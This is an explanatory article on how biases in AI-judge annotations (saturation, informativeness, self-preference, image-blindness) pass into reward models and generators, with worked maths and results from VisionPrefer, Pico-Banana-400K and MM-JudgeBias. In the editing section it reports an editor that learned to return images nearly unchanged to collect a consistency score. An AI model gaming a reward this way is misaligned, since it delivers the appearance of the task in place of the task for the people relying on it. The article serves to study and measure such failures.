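# Bias in AI-Generated Annotations and How It Passes to Models Trained on Them

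## What AI annotation is and what counts as bias

Annotation means attaching judgements to data so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. An annotator may outline a tumour in a scan, write a caption for a photograph, or choose the better of two pictures. People used to do nearly all of this work, often as contractors. Developers now use multimodal models, which take images and text as input and produce text, for a growing share of it. The developers then train other models on the resulting annotations.

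Many of these labels are preferences. An image generator has no single correct output for a prompt, so developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of two candidate outputs for the same prompt and a label marking the better one. A multimodal model that supplies these labels is called an AI judge. Its labels are AI labels, while labels from people are human labels. If an AI judge consistently errs in one direction, a model trained on its labels learns the error as if it were a human preference.

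### One pair, from prompt to retrained generator

Suppose a developer wants to improve an image generator and gives it the prompt "a grey heron in a misty river at dawn". The generator produces image A, which shows a heron in pale fog, and image B, which shows a heron in bright blue water under a blazing orange sky, with no mist. The developer sends the prompt and both images to an AI judge, with instructions to weigh visual quality and fit with the prompt, and the judge picks B. Most people would have picked A. The pair goes into the training set with B as the winner, and nothing in the record marks the choice as a mistake.

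Once there are enough pairs, the developer trains a reward model on them. The model takes a prompt and one image and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the image. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, built an early reward model by adding a small output layer to a network that already matched pictures with captions. The layer turned the network's features into a score. Their annotators ranked between four and nine images per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

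To get from pairs to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write $r(x, A)$ for the reward of image A given prompt $x$. Then the chance that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The chance of preferring one image over the other is a logistic function of the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change any predicted choice.

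Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. With $y_w$ for the image the label marks as the winner, $y_l$ for the loser and $\theta$ for the reward model's parameters, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the recorded label. A score gap of 2 in the label's favour gives a loss of 0.13, equal scores give 0.69, and a gap of 2 against it gives 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, so the heron label pushes B's score up relative to A's whether or not the label is right.

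The policy is the model the developer wants to improve, in this case the image generator. It makes new images, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the generator to raise the scores. Xu and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. After about 30 of 40 steps, their reward model's scores could already separate promising images from poor ones, so they used the score to correct the generator at one randomly chosen late step. They also continued some ordinary training on captioned pictures to keep the generator stable. On prompts from real users, people preferred the retrained generator's images to the original's in about 59% of comparisons. If the labels had favoured orange skies, this procedure would have pushed the generator towards them.

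Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), computes the reward from the policy itself instead of from a separate reward model. Up to a constant, a candidate's reward is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more probable the policy $\pi$ makes the candidate than a frozen starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, scaled by a constant $\beta$. The developer replaces $r_\theta$ in the loss above with this expression and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

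### Where AI feedback came from

The idea began with text. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless chat assistant without any human labels for harm. The assistant wrote two answers to each provocative prompt. A language model then chose the better one in a multiple-choice question that included a principle from a short written list. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, and used it to retrain the assistant. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They hoped it would be more efficient than collecting human feedback, which typically took tens of thousands of labels, and would avoid a new round of human labelling whenever the objective changed. They also acknowledged that automating the judgements might obscure how a system makes decisions.

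In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained one language model on AI labels and another on human labels, and asked people to compare the results. In the published version, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), people chose the AI-trained model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time, effectively a tie. On a separate test, they rated 88% of its answers harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels. The AI labels matched human labels on 78% of summary pairs, slightly more than the 73–77% on which people agreed with one another. That last comparison favors the AI, because the researchers kept only pairs on which a human annotator had been highly confident.

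These results cover only text and come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed, but they made AI labels respectable. They did not rule out bias, since a tie on average can hide a consistent fault on some kinds of prompt. Lee and colleagues warned that a judge's biases could pass into its labels and that training could amplify them.

AI annotation is cheaper and faster than human annotation. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human label about $0.67, at 2023 prices and without counting the cost of training annotators. Xu and colleagues needed two months of human annotation for 136,892 image pairs, whereas *Multimodal Large Language Models Make Text-to-Image Generative Models Align Better* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) collected 1.2 million AI preferences in about 15 days. An AI judge is also more consistent than a crowd of contractors, in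 a narrow sense. Every pair gets the same instructions, and with the judge's randomness setting turned low, the same pair tends to get the same answer twice, even when that answer is wrong.

### Random error and systematic bias

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of images, one image is clearly more saturated than the other, and people prefer the more saturated image in 800 pairs and the duller one in 200. Judge R is right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes at random, whatever the images look like. Judge S always picks the more saturated image. Each judge gets about 200 pairs wrong.

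| People prefer | Pairs | R correct (expected) | S correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more saturated image | 800 | 640 | 800 |
| The duller image | 200 | 160 | 0 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

R's mistakes are random errors. When people prefer the duller image, R still picks it four times out of five, so a reward model can learn that preference from R's labels. The errors make the preference look weaker but don't reverse it. If 90% of people prefer image A to image B, R's random flips reduce A's share of the labels to 74% ($0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$). The Bradley–Terry gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but A stays ahead. B might come out ahead by chance in a handful of labels, but almost never in thousands.

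S's mistakes are systematic bias because they depend on a feature of the input, saturation, and always favour the more saturated image. Saturation alone predicts every label S gives, so a reward model could fit the whole set perfectly by measuring saturation and ignoring the prompt. More data from S would not correct the bias. In a million such pairs, people would prefer the duller image in 200,000, and S would label every one of those wrongly.

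Real judges fall somewhere between R and S. One might be right on 95% of the pairs where the better image is the more saturated, but on only 20% of the others. Its overall accuracy is also 80%, so a developer who knows only that figure cannot tell which of the three judges produced the labels without breaking the errors down by feature. The feature can also be non-visual, such as length when the candidates are written answers about an image.

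### Biased compared with whom?

People often disagree about which of two images is better, although the example assumed that each pair has a settled human preference. While building their dataset, ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues had several annotators label the same 778 pairs, from 40 prompts. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers labelled pairs themselves, they agreed with one another 71.2% of the time. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reported 78.1% agreement between individual annotators for a second dataset, HPD v2.

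The images probably account for part of that difference. ImageRewardDB's images all come from Stable Diffusion, while the HPD v2 test set includes images from nine generators of very uneven quality, plus some real photographs. Within HPD v2, annotators agreed 65.2% of the time when the two images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and 93.1% of the time when they came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator. People agree less often when two images are closer in quality, and such pairs become more common as generators improve.

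Disagreement among annotators also limits how often any judge can match their labels. If a share $p$ of people prefers the more popular image in a pair, two people picked at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The 65.3% agreement on ImageRewardDB corresponds to a split of about 78 to 22, so a judge that always picks the majority's choice would match a single annotator's label at most about 78% of the time. On HPD v2, the limit is about 87%. Annotators also disagree when they give scores instead of choosing between images. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three people scored each image on a five-point scale. All three gave the same score for only about 25% of images, though their scores were within one point of each other for about 85%.

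Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which more labels can average out, and some comes from taste. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in their values as well as in attention and expertise, so a developer has to decide whether the reward model should estimate everyone's average preference, a particular group's, or each user's own. Human labels can be biased too. The HPD v2 labels come from 57 contractors, and the dataset's creators acknowledge that it may carry those contractors' biases. Bai and colleagues traced an earlier assistant's evasive answers to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

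Calling an AI judge biased means comparing it with a particular group of people who followed particular instructions. Human preference is the usual reference because the trained model is supposed to please people, though no group of annotators represents everyone.

The comparison also has to cover a batch of labels, because a single label may not show bias. Suppose people split evenly between the two images in each of 100 pairs, so neither choice is a mistake. Human labels would favour the more saturated image about 50 times. If an AI judge favours it all 100 times, its labels lean heavily towards saturation, even though none of them is wrong.

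## Producing labels with an AI judge

To label images at scale, a developer collects prompts, generates several images for each, has an AI judge rate them, and turns the ratings into preference pairs. VisionPrefer, a dataset of 1.2 million AI preferences that Wu and colleagues published in 2024, is a good worked example because they described every step and tested several alternatives. The judge was GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. Today's models are far more capable, but developers still face the same choices.

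### Prompts and images

The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of 1.5 million prompts that people had written for an image generator. Many use the same few fashionable style terms. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, an early version of the VisionPrefer paper, noted that about 15% name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% mention the website ArtStation. They had GPT-4 remove wording about resolution, sharpness, light, image quality, artists and websites, and restate the rest in one sentence. A request for a gorilla skull with a "majestic look", in the style of two named sources, became "Neon gorilla skull in a cyberpunk style." After filtering out unsafe content, they had 179,000 prompts, including both originals and rewrites.

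Rewriting prompts keeps a few styles from dominating the data, but it can also change what counts as a good image. The rewriting is meant to remove descriptions of light, among other things, so "a heron in soft dawn light" could become "a heron". A judge comparing images with the shortened prompt would then have no reason to mark down one with a blazing sky. Keeping the original prompts in the pool reduces this problem.

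For each prompt, the researchers made four images with generators picked at random from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. They also varied the guidance value, which controls how strongly a generator follows the prompt, between 3 and 12. This variety helps a reward model handle images from different sources, but it also makes some image features vary together. Stable Diffusion 1.5 images were 512 pixels wide and Stable Diffusion XL images were 1,024, so a label favouring an XL image could reflect its resolution, its style or how well it matches the prompt.

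GPT-4V tended to prefer images made with higher guidance, as people did in an earlier dataset. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign of agreement, but the judge's preference could be much stronger than people's, which would bias the labels towards high guidance.

### Rating the images

The researchers sent GPT-4V four requests per prompt, one each for prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity (whether objects have the right shape, such as hands with five fingers) and harmlessness. Each request contained all four images, and GPT-4V returned a rating from 1 to 5 and a short rationale for each image.

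The researchers chose the judge by comparing three models with human labels from two existing datasets. GPT-4V agreed with people on roughly 70% of pairs, ahead of Google's Gemini Pro Vision and well ahead of LLaVA 1.6-34B, an open model. They then had the other two models label a similar amount of data and trained a reward model on each set. The reward model trained on GPT-4V's labels was again the most accurate. A developer can run an open model privately and keep the same version for years, but here it would have been much less accurate.

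A judge can score each image or rank the images against one another. On 1,500 samples from the two human datasets, scores matched human judgments better than rankings did. Scores also can't form a cycle in which A is above B, B above C and C above A. But a five-point scale produces many ties.

The researchers also varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random the judge's output is. Higher temperatures made GPT-4V less accurate and less likely to repeat its answer on the same input, which is a reason to use a low setting.

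Rating several aspects takes more requests than asking for one overall score, but it lets a developer see which aspect went wrong. Wu and colleagues found that a reward model trained on any single aspect predicted human choices less well than one trained on the average of all four. Their tests of leaving one aspect out are less convincing. Without the labels for prompt-following, aesthetics or fidelity, the retrained generator's win rate on that aspect fell by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. Those drops are only 7 to 11 wins in roughly 440 to 540 human comparisons, which could easily be chance. Only the harmlessness labels made a large difference, which was in how often the generator produced unsafe images.

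The definitions of the aspects can introduce bias before the judge rates any images. On the aesthetics scale, "dull colors" meant a 3, "vibrant colors" a 4 and "rich colors" a 5. A judge that applied this scale faithfully would mark down a picture of a heron in pale fog for its muted colors. The top fidelity rating also required "beautiful and coordinated images", so attractiveness affected both the aesthetics and fidelity ratings.

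Putting several images in one request saves money. A request with $n$ images yields $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so four images give six. But the rating of one image can then depend on the others in the request. GPT-4V was instructed to evaluate each image separately, yet one published rationale describes an image's fit with the prompt as "not as strong as in other images". Such comparisons may do little harm to a ranking within one prompt, but they make ratings hard to compare across prompts. The order of the images may also affect the ratings, which a developer can test by swapping them.

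### From ratings to preferences

The researchers averaged the four ratings and ranked the images by the result. One of their published examples, for a prompt about minimalist summertime architecture, shows how much the ranking depends on averaging. The last column leaves out harmlessness.

| Image | Prompt-following | Aesthetics | Fidelity | Harmlessness | Average of four | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
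| 1. Person on a porch | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2. Building façade | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.00 |
| 3. Street scene | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.33 |
| 4. Person by a window | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | 4.67 |

GPT-4V gave image 4 a 3 for harmlessness because of implied nudity. Images 2 and 4 tie if all the scores are weighted equally. Image 4 wins if harmlessness is left out, and image 2 wins if harmlessness counts double. Choosing the weights therefore means making a value judgment about how much implied nudity should count against an image, and people who use an equal average can make that judgment without discussing it.

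Equal weights also don't give the aspects equal influence. Writing $s_{A,k}$ for image A's rating on aspect $k$, the gap between two images is

$$\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\big(s_{A,k} - s_{B,k}\big).$$

GPT-4V gave most images a 5 for fidelity and for harmlessness, while its prompt-following ratings were spread almost evenly from 1 to 5. An aspect on which both images get a 5 adds nothing to the gap between them, so prompt-following and aesthetics decided the winner on many pairs.

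Wu and colleagues read the high ratings as evidence that most images had no serious distortions or objectionable content, but a judge that overlooks small differences would produce the same pattern. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4V's results on MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs in which one image is known to be better. On the safety pairs, GPT-4V's accuracy was 97.6% with ties excluded and 26.5% with ties included. If ties count as errors in the second figure, GPT-4V rated about 73% of the pairs as ties and was nearly always right about the rest.

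A later experiment with image editing shows how badly an equal average can go wrong. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, trained an editor on two scores, one for carrying out the instruction and one for leaving the rest of the picture alone. With equal weights, the editor learned to return the original picture almost unchanged, because that earned a near-perfect score for consistency. Its overall result on one editing benchmark fell from 7.54 to 1.06. The researchers then used

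$$R = \text{Execution} \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times \text{Consistency}),$$

so that an edit that ignores the instruction earns almost nothing however well it preserves the picture. The result rose to 7.84.

### Cost and speed

Wu and colleagues reported their request rate rather than the cost in dollars. Each of two GPT-4V accounts handled about 10,000 requests a day over the 15 days of labelling. For comparison, Pick-a-Pic, a dataset labelled by humans, drew on 6,394 web users.

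The published numbers aren't fully consistent. Four requests for each of 179,000 prompts make 716,000 requests, which would take two accounts about 36 days at the stated rate, rather than the reported 15. Six pairs per prompt make 1.07 million pairs, not 1.2 million, even before removing ties. The 15-day figure is therefore best treated as rough, though even 36 days would be quick for a dataset of this size.

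### How VP-Score compared with models trained on human labels

The researchers trained a reward model called VP-Score on the AI labels and tested how often it predicted the human choices in three datasets. HPS v2, PickScore and ImageReward are reward models trained on human labels. The preference counts for each model's dataset come from Wu and colleagues.

| Reward model | Training preferences | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | Average |
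|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 798,000 human | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% | 71.32% |
| VP-Score | 1.2 million AI | 66.3% | 79.4% | 67.1% | 70.46% |
| PickScore | 851,000 human | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 70.40% |
| ImageReward | 137,000 human | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 66.31% |

VP-Score and PickScore are effectively tied. The averages are harmonic means, which give more weight to a model's weakest result. With an ordinary mean, PickScore leads 71.1% to 70.9%.

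The comparison puts VP-Score at a disadvantage because HPS v2 and PickScore each had their best result on the dataset that supplied their training labels, and no test dataset had supplied VP-Score's. However, VP-Score had more training labels than any of its rivals. Its four-point lead over ImageReward, which has the same design, does not establish that AI labels are better, because VP-Score also had almost nine times as many labels.

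The table shows that GPT-4V's labels carried a good deal of information about what people like. It also limits how large the bias can be, because a model that agrees with people on 79.4% of HPD v2 pairs can be wrong in a given direction on at most 20.6% of them. Accuracy alone can't show how much of that disagreement is bias, just as 80% accuracy could not distinguish judge R from judge S. Sorting the errors by feature would help, but it would still miss any bias the judge shares with the annotators. If the people who labelled a test set favoured vivid colour, a judge with the same bias would gain accuracy from it.

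A companion project on video came closer to a like-for-like comparison of AI and human labels. In *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback*, Wu, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4V rate 54,000 videos for 14,000 prompts on prompt-following and video quality, which produced the 135,000 preferences in their VideoPrefer dataset. They then trained the same reward model on different labels. Across three human-labelled test sets, it averaged 66.4% accuracy with AI labels, 65.8% with human labels and 67.5% with both. The AI labels again outnumbered the human ones. All three versions also started from HPS v2 and kept its image and text layers fixed, so even the version trained on AI labels relied on the many human judgements used to train HPS v2.

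### Practice since 2025

*Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) reviews the field and describes two approaches to automated labelling that are now common. Some developers have a multimodal model simulate human feedback, much as VisionPrefer did. Others generate a large pool of candidates and rank them with an automated evaluator.

Apple's Pico-Banana-400K combines AI labels with several rounds of filtering. Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues (2025), in *Pico-Banana-400K*, built this collection of edited photographs for about $100,000, including the cost of making the images. For edits with a single instruction, they worked as follows:

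1. They drew up a list of 35 kinds of edit and left out those that the editing model performed unreliably, such as changes to brightness or saturation.
2. One Gemini model wrote an instruction for each photograph, and Nano-Banana, Google's Gemini-based image editor, carried it out.
3. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored the edit from 0 to 1. Following the instruction counted for 40%, blending in naturally for 25%, preserving the rest of the picture for 20% and technical quality for 15%.
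4. An edit passed if it scored above about 0.7. If it failed, Nano-Banana tried again, up to three attempts in all.
5. When a later attempt passed, the researchers paired it with the earlier failure. When all three attempts failed, they discarded the case.

This produced about 258,000 successful edits and 56,000 preference pairs. The weights were chosen more deliberately than VisionPrefer's equal average, but an edit that follows the instruction poorly can still pass. If it gets full marks for everything else, it already has 0.60, so it needs only a quarter of the marks for following the instruction to reach 0.70.

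The filtering also shapes the content of the pairs, because a pair exists only if the editor first failed and then succeeded. Success rates ranged from 93% for artistic style transfer to 58% for changing a font, so easy edits would produce few failures. Instructions that the editor failed three times are missing. The editor and the judge also belong to the same model family, which creates a risk of self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to rate its own or related models' outputs too highly. Qian and colleagues don't report how often the judge agreed with people.

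Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained a judge, UnifiedReward, on existing datasets whose image-generation examples came with human ratings or votes, then used it to label new images. For each prompt, a generator made ten candidates, which the judge compared in five pairs. The judge then scored all ten, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser. Training Stable Diffusion XL on these pairs improved its PickScore from 57.8 to 68.3, compared with 62.9 for pairs chosen by comparison alone and 60.9 for pairs chosen by score alone.

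But this test used other reward models in place of people. One of them, HPS v2, was trained on the same family of human data as UnifiedReward, so the two may share biases. Picking the extremes is also risky, because if a judge overrates saturated colour, the top scorer among ten images is more likely to be saturated than an image drawn at random.

Other recent pipelines give the judge more structure. Zhao and colleagues found that models are poor at grading an edit but good at describing how two pictures differ, so they had one model list the differences before another gave a score. For newly generated images, a language model first turned the prompt into a checklist. They also rewrote some editing instructions so that the existing edits no longer matched them, because bad examples were scarce and a judge that sees only good edits has little reason to give low scores. Training a small model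 on these labels reduced its average absolute error against human scores, on a five-point scale, from 0.63 to 0.51 for generated images and from 0.87 to 0.62 for edits. This measure ignores the direction of errors, however, so a judge that always scores too high can do as well on it as one that errs both ways.

Several projects use people to check the AI's work rather than to label everything:

- *NoHumansRequired* (2025) describes automated filters that cut 3.07 million edited images to about 472,000. To check the AI scorer it used to compare datasets, the team collected three human ratings for each of 80 items per dataset. A sample that small can confirm which datasets are better overall, but it is unlikely to expose a bias that affects one kind of edit.
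- For *ReasonEdit* (2026), researchers collected written critiques of edits from several models and, in the main filtering step, kept a critique only if its scores were within 0.3 of the average human score on every aspect.
- Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, had a model write a separate list of yes-or-no criteria for each image. Experts reviewed the lists and calibrated the resulting scores for about 20,000 generated images and 28,000 edits. A model trained on that data then ranked the images in about 4,000 new preference pairs, so any error the experts missed could return as a preference.

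Some developers no longer store a dataset of labels before training. *Uniworld-V2* (2025) describes a shift towards using a multimodal model directly as the reward while the generator trains. This leaves no finished batch of labels to check in advance, so a developer has to sample the judge's scores during training.

Human labelling has grown at the same time. *EditReward* (2025) introduced about 200,000 human-labelled edits and listed "model-derived bias risks" as VisionPrefer's weakness. Trained annotators produced the million-scale *EditHF-1M* (2026). *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million pairs of human votes. Because that model scores general appeal and doesn't explicitly check images against the prompt, the paper added separate scores for whether an image contains what the user asked for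 and whether it adds anything they didn't ask for.

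## Typical errors when an AI judges text about an image

Developers also have AI judges compare captions, or answers to questions about a photograph, and use the labels to train multimodal assistants. The judge may choose an answer because it is fluent or detailed, without checking it against the image. This can happen even though the task seems easier than judging pictures, since the image usually shows whether a sentence about it is true.

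### Informativeness bias

In one test, an AI judge saw a photograph of a park bench and two answers to a question about the park's name. Answer A correctly said that the image did not show the name. Answer B gave a name and claimed that it appeared on the bench. People preferred A, but the judge chose B. Yet when researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the image gave no clue to the name.

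In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) use the term "informativeness bias" for a judge model's tendency to prefer the answer that says more, even when the image contradicts it. They studied this bias on two benchmarks of answer pairs with human labels. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 7,756 pairs from 14 datasets, and VL-RewardBench has 1,247 harder pairs, on which several smaller models had made mistakes. They first checked the human labels and corrected the errors they found.

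They began by taking the image away. Their image reliance score is the difference this makes:

$$\text{image reliance} = \text{accuracy with the image} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with people on 66.45% of pairs in the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark when it was given the image and 65.46% when it wasn't. Across six judges, removing the image lowered scores by less than 3 points on that benchmark and less than 5 on VL-RewardBench. Two judges did slightly better on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image.

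To find out whether informativeness was guiding the judges instead, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair. It saw only the text and considered helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail, but not accuracy. Human annotators given the same task agreed with it on 91% of a sample from one benchmark and 94% from the other. The bias score compares a judge's accuracy on two kinds of pair:

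$$\text{bias} = \text{Acc}_{\text{people prefer the more informative answer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{people prefer the less informative answer}}.$$

For GPT-4o the gap was 59 points. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, so informativeness was misleading in those. If $a$ is GPT-4o's accuracy on the misleading pairs, its accuracy on the others is $a + 59$, and

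$$0.68\,(a + 59) + 0.32\,a = 66.45,$$

which gives $a \approx 26.3\%$ on the misleading pairs and 85.3% on the rest. With equal numbers of each kind, GPT-4o's overall accuracy would be about 56%, not far above a coin toss. A rule that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on the actual benchmark, slightly more than GPT-4o, without looking at a single image.

The last column below gives how often each judge chose the more informative answer, calculated the same way. People chose it in 68% of pairs.

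| Judge | Accuracy when people prefer the more informative answer | Accuracy when they prefer the less informative one | Bias score | Judge picks the more informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 79% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 74% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 66% |

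The last column matters because an unbiased annotator would not necessarily have a bias score of 0. Zou and colleagues give people a score of 0 only because they treat the human labels as correct. A second group of annotators would probably score above 0. Suppose that in every pair, 68% of people prefer the more informative answer. A second annotator would then match the first one's label 68% of the time when it favoured the more informative answer and 32% of the time when it didn't, a gap of 36 points. Real pairs are less uniform, so the true gap would be smaller, but Phi-4-multimodal's 29.5 points may reflect this kind of disagreement, since it picks the more informative answer about as often as people do. GPT-4o picks it much more often, so its labels do lean towards detail.

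More informative answers also tend to be longer, and earlier research on text found that AI judges favour longer answers, but length explains only part of the effect. When Zou and colleagues split the pairs by length instead of informativeness, the gap in accuracy was 10 to 31 points smaller for the five judges in the table. They then had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, but no new facts, and kept only pairs whose lengths were then within five words of each other. GPT-4o's bias score on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Across four judges and both benchmarks, scores after padding ranged from 26 to 45.5. Some of the remaining bias could come from the padding itself, since repetition is a good reason to mark an answer down and the padded answer was probably the less informative one in most pairs.

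### Whether judges use the image at all

A small change in a judge's overall accuracy can hide larger changes in its verdicts. Zou and colleagues describe judges as nearly blind to images, but they also found that the image helped more on misleading pairs and that removing it raised the bias score by up to 18.6 points. Suppose that without the image a judge's overall accuracy falls by 1 point while its bias score rises by 10. Its accuracy must then have dropped by about 8 points on the misleading pairs, where the image had been correcting some mistakes, and risen by about 2 on the others.

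Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) also argue in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that image removal measures whether a judge reacts to the presence of an image, not whether it uses the image's content. In their audit, four proprietary judges changed their verdicts on 77% of items when the image was blank and on 57% when it was a real image from the wrong item. Four open models changed more verdicts for a wrong image (41%) than for a blank one (24%).

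Their alternative keeps the real image and changes the text. The judge scores two versions of a worked answer that differ in one visual claim, which is true in one and false in the other. A judge that ignored the image would favour the true version at most half the time. The nine judges beat that rate in 27 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset. GPT-4o averaged 65% and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest judge tested, averaged 87%. The datasets were small, with about 100 items in each of the two main ones and around 20 in each of the others. Even so, judges that ignored the image would be unlikely to get these results. Most of these judges use the image, but several use it unreliably.

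### What happens when the image or the question changes

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) examines in more detail when judges overlook the image. It tests 26 models on 1,804 samples from 29 existing benchmarks. A judge first scores an answer from 1 to 10, given the question and the image. The researchers then change the input in one of nine ways and have the judge score it again. Five of the changes remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should fall. The other four don't affect the answer's quality, so the score should stay the same.

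Each group of changes has its own metric. With $y$ for the first score and $\hat{y}$ for the second, Bias-Deviation measures how far the score falls when it should:

$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(y-\hat{y})_+}{y-1}\;\middle|\;y>1\right],$$

where $(y-\hat{y})_+$ is the drop in score, or 0 if the score rises. Bias-Conformity measures how steady the score stays when nothing important has changed:

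$$\text{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\;10-y)}\right].$$

The best value of both BD and BC is 1. Suppose a judge gives an answer 9 out of 10, then gives it 5 after a black rectangle replaces the image. The score falls by 4 out of a possible 8, so BD is 0.5. If the judge gives the answer 8 after a slight rotation of the original image, BC is $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$.

Neither metric is much use alone. A judge that gave every answer a 9 would have a perfect BC and a BD of 0. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, where models judged recordings of simulated tasks. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts in two display formats, but only because it rejected nearly every recording, including the successful ones.

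The table gives results for three of the strongest proprietary models in *MM-JudgeBias*, all with reasoning on. The averages cover 30 sets of results, because four of the 26 models ran both with and without reasoning.

| Change to the input | Metric | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | BD | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 | 0.287 |
| No question | BD | 0.278 | 0.589 | 0.211 | 0.317 |
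| Black image and no question | BD | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.200 | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | BD | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | BD | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 | 0.516 |
| Image description added to the question | BC | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
| Irrelevant image added to a text-only task | BC | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.961 | 0.905 |
| Rotation, colour and similar changes | BC | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.867 | 0.835 |
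| Words from the question printed on the image | BC | 0.933 | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.874 |

The models differ most when the image is replaced with a black one. If every original score had been 9, Gemini 3 Pro's average would have fallen to 1.7 and GPT-5.1's only to 7.5. GPT-5.1 still gave high scores without the image or the question, when it had nothing to check the answer against. General ability therefore doesn't predict performance on these tests well. Reasoning usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5's score on the black-image test from 0.539 to 0.680.

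Nearly every judge detected when the question didn't match the answer, which requires only comparing two pieces of text, but many missed a mismatched image. In one example, the question was whether the figures in a financial report added up to the stated budget, and the researchers replaced the report with a photograph of elephants. The judge flagged the image as unrelated, then graded the answer on whether its sums were internally consistent.

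The results for missing questions are harder to interpret. A full answer often makes its question obvious, so a judge that scores the answer highly without seeing the question may have made a reasonable guess at it. This could be why even Gemini 3 Pro's BD was only 0.278.

A broader objection is that nobody can judge an answer about a black rectangle, so requiring a number forces the judge into an error. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three judges that were allowed to abstain. The scores below combine all nine changes, except in the last two columns, which cover only the three that removed the image, the question or both. Both sets exclude cases where the judge abstained.

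| Judge | Abstained | Overall score, before | Overall score, with abstention | Missing-input score, before | Missing-input score, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 17.2% | 0.612 | 0.595 | 0.223 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.1% | 0.660 | 0.607 | 0.377 | 0.176 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 6.5% | 0.647 | 0.605 | 0.308 | 0.176 |

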